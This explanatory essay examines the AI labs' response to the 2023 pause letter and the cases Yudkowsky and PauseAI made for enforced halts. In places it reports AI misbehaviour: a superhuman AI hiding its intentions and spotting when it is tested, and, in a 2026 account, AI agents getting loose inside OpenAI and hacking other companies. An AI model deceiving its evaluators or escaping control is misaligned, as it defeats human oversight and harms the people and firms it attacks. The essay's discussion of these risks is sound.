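# How Eliezer Yudkowsky and PauseAI judged the AI labs' response to the 2023 pause letter

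## What the pause letter asked for and what the labs did next

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, its newest language model, about a week earlier, and Microsoft and Google were rushing out similar products. The letter became news around the world on 29 March. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Elon Musk.

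Some people who shared FLI's worry thought the request too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, immediately called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded that spring, held protests calling for governments to impose a pause. People now cite the companies' conduct over the following six months as evidence in that dispute, usually by saying "the labs did not pause". That statement combines several claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

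### The request

Developers produce a model like GPT-4 from data in a long computation called a training run. They measure the scale of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. FLI's request concerned only training, not the separate, later decision to use the finished model or release it to the public.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". FLI did not specify how quickly the labs had to act.

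The pause letter's first choice was a voluntary pause, which companies adopt without legal compulsion. The proposal was close to a coordinated pause, which each party keeps to on condition that the others do. A unilateral pause, by one company while its rivals carried on, would not have met the letter's terms. The fallback was a mandated pause, which governments impose and enforce.

FLI wanted the labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, open to outside audit, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, FLI conceded that the wider programme of regulators, audits and liability rules would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

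The request was narrow. In the same FAQ, FLI said it was not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market, and it described the letter's addressees as "a very small pool of actors". A company could have kept selling GPT-4, connected it to new tools or trained a model of equal strength and still complied with the letter. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Josh Hawley described the letter as a call for a moratorium on any further AI development. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed it, corrected him, saying it covered only "systems like GPT-5".

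FLI also said it asked the labs together because it believed the companies would themselves like a pause "but might feel competitive pressure" to keep training, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leads to a result that they all like less than cooperation.

FLI had suggested no way to verify a pause, as Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* pointed out on the day the letter broke. Asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, FLI proposed training compute as a good proxy and said that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. It could hardly have given an exact one, since outsiders could only estimate GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI had declined to disclose the figure, citing competition and safety, in a passage that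 Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* quotes.

### OpenAI

An early draft of the letter mistakenly referred to "the currently-being-trained GPT-5", and FLI removed the phrase. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told Wired on 29 March that the company was not training GPT-5. In February, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had inferred from Nvidia's chip sales that training was under way.

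Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter on 13 April at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023), he called it "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Of training GPT-5, he said, "We are not and won't for some time." He added that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out. He probably meant the plugins OpenAI had announced in March, which let the model browse the web and run code.

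Altman gave his fullest answer on 16 May, when Hawley asked him in the Senate whether he would pause for six months. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* runs the reply on under Hawley's name. Altman repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and added that it had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he rejected a "calendar clock pause". He argued that what mattered was whether a model had passed audits and safety standards, and said he did not know what everyone would do after a six-month pause. He expected that OpenAI would some day meet something it did not understand and would need to stop, but said it had seen nothing yet that would keep it from training the next model. Altman stated no threshold, so his answer falls short of a conditional commitment, which is a promise to stop if a model reaches a stated danger threshold before the safeguards are ready.

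In June he repeated the denial at a conference in Delhi. Business Standard's *OpenAI not training GPT-5 for now, will take a lot of time* (2023) quoted him as saying "We are nowhere close to it" and reported that OpenAI was still working on the ideas it needed and that more safety audits had to come first. Almost a year later, on 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", meaning a model at or near the highest capability of its time. The company did not call it GPT-5.

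FLI's six months ended on 22 September 2023, and the plans Altman described to the Senate extended to mid-November. If he told the truth, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 at any point during the six months FLI had asked for. This rests on the company's word, since nobody outside could inspect its computers.

OpenAI was, however, training at least one other large model that spring, code-named Arrakis. The Decoder says it was meant to match GPT-4 at a lower running cost, so the letter did not cover it. OpenAI dropped Arrakis by the middle of 2023. People with knowledge of the matter told The Information that this was because the model ran less efficiently than the company had hoped.

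### Google and the others

Google was training the kind of model FLI had asked it not to train. On 10 May, seven weeks after the date on the letter, Google (2023) launched a language model called PaLM 2 at its annual developer conference, along with more than 25 products built on it. It also announced a successor, Gemini, which was "still in training" and already showed "impressive multimodal capabilities not seen in prior models" (a multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text). Google promised to test Gemini rigorously for safety before releasing it, but did not mention stopping the training run.

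"Prior models" might mean only Google's own. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, the division that built Gemini, was more direct in a June interview with Wired. According to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind's CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT*, his engineers were making a system "more capable than that behind OpenAI's ChatGPT". Google unveiled Gemini in December but held back the largest version, Ultra, until the following year to finish its safety tests. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* ranked Ultra as the main rival to OpenAI's best model.

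Gemini Ultra probably took more compute to train than GPT-4, and so probably crossed the line by FLI's own proxy, but the public evidence does not allow a firmer conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and Gemini Ultra's at 5.0 × 10²⁵, about 2.4 times as much. It labels both figures low-precision. It based the GPT-4 estimate on the hardware and the length of the training run. For Gemini Ultra, it combined some known hardware details with a second method, which estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried that second method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The 2.4-fold gap is therefore not much larger than the average error of one of the methods behind it. Hassabis's statement still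 makes clear what Google was trying to build.

The other well-known releases of those months are weak evidence of whether the labs complied. Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, released Claude 2 in July, and Meta released Llama 2. Epoch's list of models that it estimates used 10²⁵ operations or more, roughly half of GPT-4's scale, includes neither of them, nor PaLM 2, though Epoch adds that 22 further models might belong on the list. As far as outsiders can tell, then, FLI had never asked anyone to stop training these models, and a release in May or July does not show when the training took place. The number of new models is also weak evidence. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, counted more than 40 from 2023 with over 10²³ operations, but that threshold is about a two-hundredth of GPT-4's compute, and the letter's request concerned only the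 largest models.

### Three meanings of "the labs did not pause"

No lab appears to have announced a pause in response to the letter. Luke Hurst, in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, concluded for Euronews that the major players "did not press the pause button". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead". FLI, which had every reason to publicize any lab that paused, wrote in its September newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, that "a pause never materialized". None of the three pieces mentions a company that stopped.

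Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, which makes image generators, signed the letter. In doing so he called on the whole industry to pause, but he did not commit his own company to anything. The White House also gathered voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies that summer. Those commitments covered matters such as testing and security, and none included a promise to hold back a training run.

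By its own account, Google was training a model meant to surpass GPT-4 during the six months FLI wanted labs to pause. This is the best evidence that FLI's request failed. FLI had asked for a pause that included all key actors, and Google was one of them, so its training run was enough to rule out the coordinated pause, whatever OpenAI did.

The strongest claim, that every lab was training such a model, does not hold up. OpenAI denied it four times between March and June, once before a Senate subcommittee. The public record of those months shows no run above GPT-4's scale at Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft, but it can't rule one out, since labs can train large models without announcing them, as Rahman and colleagues caution. When Senator Cory Booker said at the May hearing, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race", he described the mood fairly, but no one could know that it was true of training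 runs.

OpenAI's response was neither clear defiance nor compliance. By Altman's account, the company refrained from the training that FLI wanted stopped, and for longer than FLI had asked. But OpenAI was already not training GPT-5 on the day the letter became news, so the letter cannot have been what stopped it. Altman instead cited missing ideas, unfinished audits, and a belief that the field was "at the end of the era" of "giant, giant models". BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) quotes that last remark from an MIT event that April.

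Altman's denials also concerned a product name, whereas FLI had asked labs not to train any model more capable than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, took 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The estimates are too rough to distinguish that from GPT-4's figure, and OpenAI has not published when it trained GPT-4 Turbo. To comply, Altman would have had to promise publicly that OpenAI would train nothing stronger than GPT-4 before late September, and give outsiders some way to check. He instead described the company's current plans and told the senators that he saw no reason not to train the next model.

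## Yudkowsky's case for an indefinite worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and many people regard him as a founder of that field. He responded to the pause letter with an article in TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023).

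TIME published Yudkowsky's op-ed at 6:01 p.m. Eastern time on 29 March, the day the letter became news. He later said the magazine had given him one day to write it. No lab had yet had time to comply with the letter or ignore it, so he could not have been judging what the labs did in the six months that followed. He was explaining why they kept going, and he expected them to continue.

### Why he thought six months too little

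Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He argued that developers don't know how to make such an AI care about people, because they produce these systems by adjusting huge arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret. An AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to spare them if it could use their atoms for something else. He thought humanity would do about as well in a conflict with it as a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He allowed that people could in principle build such an AI and survive, but only with preparation and scientific insights that nobody yet had.

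Yudkowsky had little room to defend all this in an op-ed. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which he co-wrote for MIRI, gives some of the missing reasoning. It argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superhuman AI would very likely pursue goals of its own, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky also thought the safety work would be slow. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. The analogy is loose, since he didn't list the problems to solve or estimate how long each would take. Still, it shows how far he was from FLI, since thirty years is sixty times as long as the pause FLI had asked for.

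Yudkowsky argued that engineers could not learn from failures with superhuman AI as they usually do, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. He also thought a lab could not safely continue until it got close to the danger and then stop, because it might cross the critical line without noticing.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky answered the objection that labs can practise on weaker systems first. He argued that some methods that work on weaker AIs would fail on much smarter ones, and that a superhuman AI might hide its intentions until it was ready to act. He added that the newest models can usually detect when someone is testing them. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked at several labs, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

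Yudkowsky made a separate argument that the labs had to be forced to stop. Many of their researchers, he wrote, believed they were heading for a catastrophe but kept working because others would go on even if they quit. He concluded that the rest of humanity should step in and "help the industry solve its collective action problem".

FLI had described the same competitive pressure, and 1,386 employees of leading AI companies later confirmed it in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But FLI hoped a joint public promise would relieve the pressure, and Yudkowsky did not argue in the op-ed that such a promise would fail. He mostly disagreed with FLI about how bad the danger was and how long it would take to fix.

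Yudkowsky said that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and that he respected the people who had signed the letter. He refused to sign because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Friends had also told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the risk, tended to say that maybe nobody should build such an AI. He thought those people deserved to hear how bad things were, and that it would be dishonest to tell them six months would fix it. He wrote that he would have backed a plan for survival that needed only a six-month moratorium, if one had existed.

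### The lab conduct he cited

The op-ed contains little evidence about how labs behave, and all of it predates the letter. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's new Bing search engine would make Google "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how far the industry was from treating the danger seriously. Nadella was boasting about a search product, however. His remark shows that he enjoyed the competition, but we can't tell from it whether Microsoft would have joined a pause that its rivals also kept.

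Yudkowsky also criticized OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do the work of alignment. He thought that hearing this plan should be enough to make any sensible person panic, and he said DeepMind had no plan at all. If he was right, the labs weren't ready to build superhuman AI safely. That is a reason to want them stopped, but whether they would stop if asked is a separate question.

### The halt he proposed

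Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He might have allowed an exception for AIs trained only to solve biology problems, without text from the internet, but he would have dropped it at once if it complicated matters. He wrote that if the United States went first, China had to see that the United States wasn't seeking an advantage.

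Yudkowsky also wanted governments to shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the specialized chips that companies use to train AI. Governments would cap the compute used to train any system and lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms can produce equally capable models with less compute. If researchers found a way to train the same model with half the compute, governments would have to halve the cap to keep the same limit on capability.

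To enforce all this, governments would track every GPU sold and agree to stop the forbidden work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted them to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to state openly that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

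Some readers called this a demand for violence, and others thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter over the next two days. On 30 March, in the first of two notes on the TIME piece, he argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that a writer who asks for a law should admit it. He said that a treaty that works may require sanctions or even a war, and that he had stated this openly so that people could argue his treaty wasn't worth it. But he insisted that lawful force differs from unlawful force. In his 2026 essay he explained that people can predict lawful force and avoid it by following known rules.

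On 31 March he explained that he had meant governments should destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. But he saw a precedent in Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He argued that a plan requiring every country's consent would be impossible, though he didn't expect governments to adopt his own plan either.

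By 2026 Yudkowsky was describing the policy in milder terms. MIRI had drafted a treaty under which countries would gather the chips for large AI systems into a limited number of datacenters and use them only under international supervision. He still defended the airstrike clause.

### How certain does he have to be?

Yudkowsky is extremely confident. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalled that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5 percent. Reviewers challenged this confidence when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A reviewer for Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, and The Argument's reviewer, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, found that the book relied on two premises it barely argued for.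 In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized the book's evidence, though they run an AI company and so have a stake in whether the book is right.

Yudkowsky's record gives some grounds for doubt. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled that he once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but also pointed out that an overconfident person can still be right.

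The case for a halt does not require as much certainty of extinction as Yudkowsky has. Suppose AI will kill everyone with probability p if nobody halts it, and a halt would cut this risk in half. Suppose also that enforcing the halt adds a probability w of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the halt saves an expected share p/2 of humanity and loses an expected share w/2 to war, so it is worthwhile whenever p is greater than w. If p is 99.5 percent, governments should accept almost any risk of war. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, once suggested a 10 percent chance of extinction within twenty years, and later said he thought it was above 50 percent. Even at 10 percent, the halt is worthwhile if it adds less than a 10 percent chance of such a war.

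These numbers are only illustrative, and the hardest to defend is the estimate of how much the halt would reduce the risk. The calculation also leaves out what people would lose by waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He runs Anthropic and has an interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, many people would die during a thirty-year halt whom AI could have saved. A modest risk of extinction can therefore justify some kind of halt, but Yudkowsky needs something closer to certainty to justify a halt with no end date and a readiness to risk nuclear war over it.

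### War and lost allies

Osirak is a poor precedent for the hardest cases. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the holdouts Yudkowsky used as examples, Russia in 2023 and North Korea in 2026, both have them. He doubted that North Korea would use them in response to a strike on a datacenter, because that would end badly for North Korea and its leaders probably know it. This is ordinary deterrence, which depends on the other side believing the threat, so he wanted governments to spell it out in advance. He argued that unclear warnings had helped to start both world wars.

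He was also assuming that the great powers would be on the same side. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration answered calls for a slowdown by saying America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Governments can stop a race between companies in their own country, but they are also racing each other, and no higher authority can stop them. Yudkowsky replies that the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but still worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither wanted a nuclear war. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on leaders fearing superhuman AI as much as their predecessors feared the bomb. Until they do, threatening airstrikes against holdouts won't help, because there is no treaty for them to join.

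Some people who shared his fears worried that the op-ed's talk of airstrikes would damage their cause by discrediting them with researchers who wanted to use AI but were open to making it safer. Yudkowsky accepted that risk. "Will some people be turned off? Maybe," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, adding that someone had to say what was happening. In the 2026 essay he argued that softer wording wouldn't have helped, because critics would then have said he hadn't realized that a treaty needs enforcing.

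He also dismisses half measures. In remarks to the New York Times that The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* reproduces, he said he would count the book a success only if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down. He called anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". That is unlikely to encourage people who work on testing models or on more limited regulation, and he would probably need the support of many of them to get a treaty.

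### What he later said about the labs

Yudkowsky appears never to have cited the labs' conduct after the pause letter as proof that voluntary pauses fail, and his argument didn't depend on how they behaved. In remarks to the New York Times, he called OpenAI's management worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees better, but said the law should treat them all alike.

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of why labs won't stop. He wanted to show that such attacks were useless as well as wrong, so he argued that everyone in the industry is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. And if a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips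 it no longer needed.

This is a good argument that a unilateral pause would achieve little. But in each of his examples one person or company drops out and the others carry on, while FLI had asked all the key labs to stop together.

Yudkowsky also wrote in that essay that the industry selects for founders and investors who can't see the difficulties. He argued that if Elon Musk could be talked out of his optimism, he wouldn't be running an AI company, and that the same was true of the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. People like that wouldn't agree to a joint pause even if their rivals did. He supported this mainly with Musk's plan to make a superintelligence safe by having it value truth, which is weak evidence about a whole industry. Amodei's essay that September is some evidence against his claim, since Amodei wrote there that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable.

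Yudkowsky has criticized the labs' more recent conduct on other grounds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. They complained that OpenAI didn't begin to admit what had happened until the end of July. One of the hacked companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Axios reported that the break-in prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development. So a lab will sometimes choose to pause some of its work, at least after an accident. That would hardly reassure Yudkowsky, who expects the first accident with a superhuman AI to kill everyone.

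Amodei's call to slow down also fell well short of a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as writing on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Yudkowsky has believed since before the pause letter that superhuman AI can't be built safely, at least with anything like present methods.

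## PauseAI's case that governments must impose the pause

Joep Meindertsma, a software engineer who ran a technology company, put his job on hold in the spring of 2023 to campaign against building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he founded the group in Utrecht in May. By then the labs had had more than a month to respond to the pause letter, whereas Yudkowsky had written his op-ed before any lab could answer it.

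He thought there was very little time. In *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023), he said there was "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine in the next couple of months. Nobody did, though he had spoken only of a chance. He most feared that an AI would find security flaws nobody else knew about. By mid-June PauseAI had nearly 300 members.

### The first protests

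PauseAI gives conflicting accounts of its first protest. In its history, the group names a demonstration outside Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May. But its list of past protests includes earlier gatherings at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI calls the OpenAI protest, which organizers announced on 5 May, the "first PauseAI protest".

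The London protest was probably the first, by a day. PauseAI (2023) called it "this first protest" in its plan and hoped for up to 30 people. Jones reported in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* that two campaigners, Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart, launched it with a table and a banner, and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. Foot remembered it in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* as a "two-man demo". In PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), the San Francisco organizers nevertheless billed theirs as the first protest in history about AI safety. Brussels may have been the first protest that Meindertsma ran himself, which would explain why the group's history starts there. PauseAI can't be disowning the earlier two, since its list marks other gatherings as "not officially PauseAI" but not those.

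Politico counted five people at the Brussels protest. The London organizers planned to hand out copies of FLI's letter and possibly Yudkowsky's op-ed, so the movement drew on both from the start.

### The argument in the Brussels press release

In its press release for Brussels, PauseAI (2023) gave its clearest early explanation of why governments had to act. It began by writing that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of superhuman AI ending humanity, and asked whether readers would board a plane if half its engineers thought it that likely to crash. Experts had therefore asked the big AI companies to pause. PauseAI wanted to use the pause to write laws, work on alignment and let society adjust.

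PauseAI wrote that AI companies appeared "not willing to voluntarily jeopardize their competitive positions by stopping", and concluded that governments had to impose the pause. It added that a single country would find this hard, because countries also have reasons not to go first, so it called for an international summit.

PauseAI reached this verdict when only two of FLI's six months had passed. FLI had asked the labs to stop immediately, so two months without an announcement from any of them was some evidence for the verdict, and PauseAI did hedge. But PauseAI named no training run. It did not mention Google's statement two weeks earlier that it was training Gemini, which would have been PauseAI's best example, or Altman's Senate testimony one week earlier that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, which was evidence against the verdict. Instead, PauseAI argued from incentives, describing the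 companies as stuck in a race to the bottom in which safety gives way to capability. That argument depended little on what the labs had done since March.

The companies' incentives don't fully support PauseAI's conclusion. They explain why no company would stop alone, but FLI had asked the labs to stop together. PauseAI didn't explain in the press release why the companies couldn't do that.

The gap is more obvious in PauseAI's treatment of countries, because it hoped that they could agree at a summit to pause together even though they also compete. The best defence of treating companies differently is that governments can inspect datacenters and punish firms that cheat, which rival firms can't do to each other.

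Meindertsma made the same case to Khatsenkova in June. "We can't just ask nicely for companies to stop their AI development," he said, arguing that they were under too much competitive pressure. He thought nations competed in the same way, so he wanted one government to take the lead and organize a summit.

PauseAI still appealed to the companies directly, though. On the page that carried the press release, the group argued that Microsoft was in a good position to back a pause because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The San Francisco organizers used almost the same words to ask OpenAI to back one. The London organizers wanted to put social pressure on Google DeepMind and other companies.

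### A pause redefined as a ban

That summer Meindertsma made the case at greater length in TIME with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to human survival. They defined an AI pause as a government ban on training any model likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. This definition excludes the voluntary pause that FLI had wanted from the labs and covers only the government moratorium that FLI had proposed as a fallback.

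Barten and Meindertsma also dropped the six-month limit. A company could train a more capable model only after convincing regulators that it would not escape human control. Before that, researchers would have to solve the alignment problem "decisively". Society would also have to work out whose values such an AI should follow, since Altman and a textile worker in Bangladesh might want very different things from it.

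PauseAI did not trust the labs to pause voluntarily while competing with each other. Its main example was that OpenAI had tested and adjusted GPT-4 for seven months and published a detailed safety report, while months later "a panicked Google" released PaLM 2 without mentioning similar tests. This shows something about how carefully companies test a model before release, but little about whether they would pause training. As far as outsiders can tell, PaLM 2 was also too small for the pause letter to cover. Gemini would have been a much better example, but PauseAI did not mention it. The seven months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 also show that a company can lead the race and still take some time over safety.

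To enforce the ban, governments would judge a model's likely capabilities by its training compute and adjust for better algorithms, much as Yudkowsky had proposed. Barten and Meindertsma thought this realistic because only large companies and datacenters could train such models. They wanted the United States and Britain, where the leading labs were, to act first and "on very short notice". An international treaty would follow, perhaps at the summit Britain was planning for the autumn. They thought it might be unwise to leave China out. Later, governments would also have to make sure that nobody could use new consumer hardware for large-scale training. Unlike Yudkowsky, they did not discuss using force against countries that refused.

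This order of events partly addresses the worry in the press release that no country wants to go first. If nearly all the leading labs are in two countries, those two can stop the race for a while before anyone else catches up. But each must still be willing to give up its lead. Barten and Meindertsma expected that measures that looked unrealistic in 2023 could quickly gain support once people understood the danger. More than three years later, no government has imposed such a ban.

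### The autumn protests

In October, a month after FLI's six months had run out, PauseAI held protests in several countries, ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. PauseAI (2023) counted eight countries, while *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an announcement from the day before, listed seven locations in six countries.

By then PauseAI could have judged the labs on the whole period. In its press release, it recalled that experts had asked for a six-month halt but did not say how the labs had responded. It criticized politicians instead, complaining that no law then in preparation would prevent or even delay superintelligence. It blamed lobbying, since politicians were mostly meeting the heads of AI companies. Matt Clifford, who was organizing the summit for the prime minister, had already said that a pause "would be premature". Stewart was a little more hopeful,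 telling Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, that the British government seemed to be taking the problem seriously compared with others.

PauseAI asked policymakers to restrict training before it began, because a new capability is hard to contain once somebody has it. It asked much less of the companies. It acknowledged that many of them feared AI but were "locked in a race", and asked them to "be vocal about supporting a pause in principle". It argued that companies willing to sign statements that AI could kill everyone should also show that they would rather not build it if they had the choice.

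On 1 November the group took the same demands to Bletchley Park. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described placards reading "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". PauseAI (2023) also called for an "immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development". This went well beyond FLI's request, and the indefinite length brought PauseAI closer to Yudkowsky's position.

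### Why the pause has to be global

In the current version of its standing proposal, dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can make such systems safe and the public can keep them "under democratic control". It accepts that this might never happen, and it wants nobody ever to train such systems if nobody can solve the alignment problem.

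PauseAI's reasoning is more careful here than in its Brussels press release. It writes that we can't expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage by pausing for a long time "if other countries or companies do not do the same". That condition, which was missing from the press release, limits the claim to unilateral pauses and makes it much easier to defend. The argument hardly depends on the labs' response to the pause letter, which PauseAI doesn't cite as evidence.

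Every member of the United Nations would have to sign the proposed treaty. It would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to approve large training runs and the release of finished models. To catch secret runs, governments could track chips, inspect datacenters, monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this is feasible because so few companies make the necessary hardware. Its paper *The Feasibility of a Pause* points out that only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

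The proposal counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The compute limit is about half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, so it would cover GPT-4 itself. Companies have since trained many models with well over that much compute. In its FAQ, PauseAI used to call for a ban on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but now calls for a ban on "more powerful general AI systems".

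There is some tension in the proposal over who should pause first. PauseAI says that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, especially the United States, but also that we can't expect countries to pause for long unless others do. One can urge a country to pause without expecting it to, but PauseAI also has a more substantial answer. In its piece on feasibility, it argues that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would stop the most advanced work, because China and the rest of the world seemed "pretty far behind". They could join the treaty later. That argument is weaker now that the best Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones. An American ban would gain little time unless China soon joined it.

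### What PauseAI asks of the companies

PauseAI has kept protesting outside the labs, and its demands there have varied. In February 2024 it joined another group, No AGI, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, the protesters pleaded with engineers to quit their work on advanced AI. Engineers who quit would be making a personal sacrifice that would do little to slow OpenAI's rivals.

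In June 2025 PauseAI made a narrower complaint, in a protest with the message "Stick to your commitments". At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had signed safety commitments that covered testing its models and being open about the process. PauseAI (2025) accused the company of breaking them in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and safety experts could find no testing report. Google DeepMind told Foot that it was committed to developing AI safely and would keep providing information about its testing.

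Google's handling of its Seoul commitments is better evidence for distrusting voluntary measures than the labs' response to the pause letter, because Google had made a promise, whereas no lab had promised to pause. But the Seoul commitments concerned testing and disclosure, and they left Google some discretion over outside evaluation. Google would also have given up far less by keeping them than by halting its largest training runs.

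The group returned to its earlier request in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta to demand that the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly support a pause. It called this "the first step towards binding international regulation". Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also reported a peak crowd of about 300, and quoted a co-organizer's count of 500 over the day. Many came because of other worries, such as the water datacenters use or AI companies' use of artists' work, so the turnout overstates support for PauseAI's argument.

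Asking companies to support a pause doesn't contradict the claim that they won't pause alone. A company that stops by itself gives its rivals an advantage. If it only says that it would accept a ban on everyone, it gives up little until the ban takes effect, when its rivals must stop too. PauseAI blames industry lobbying for the lack of legislation, and governments could pass a ban more easily if the companies had already asked for one.

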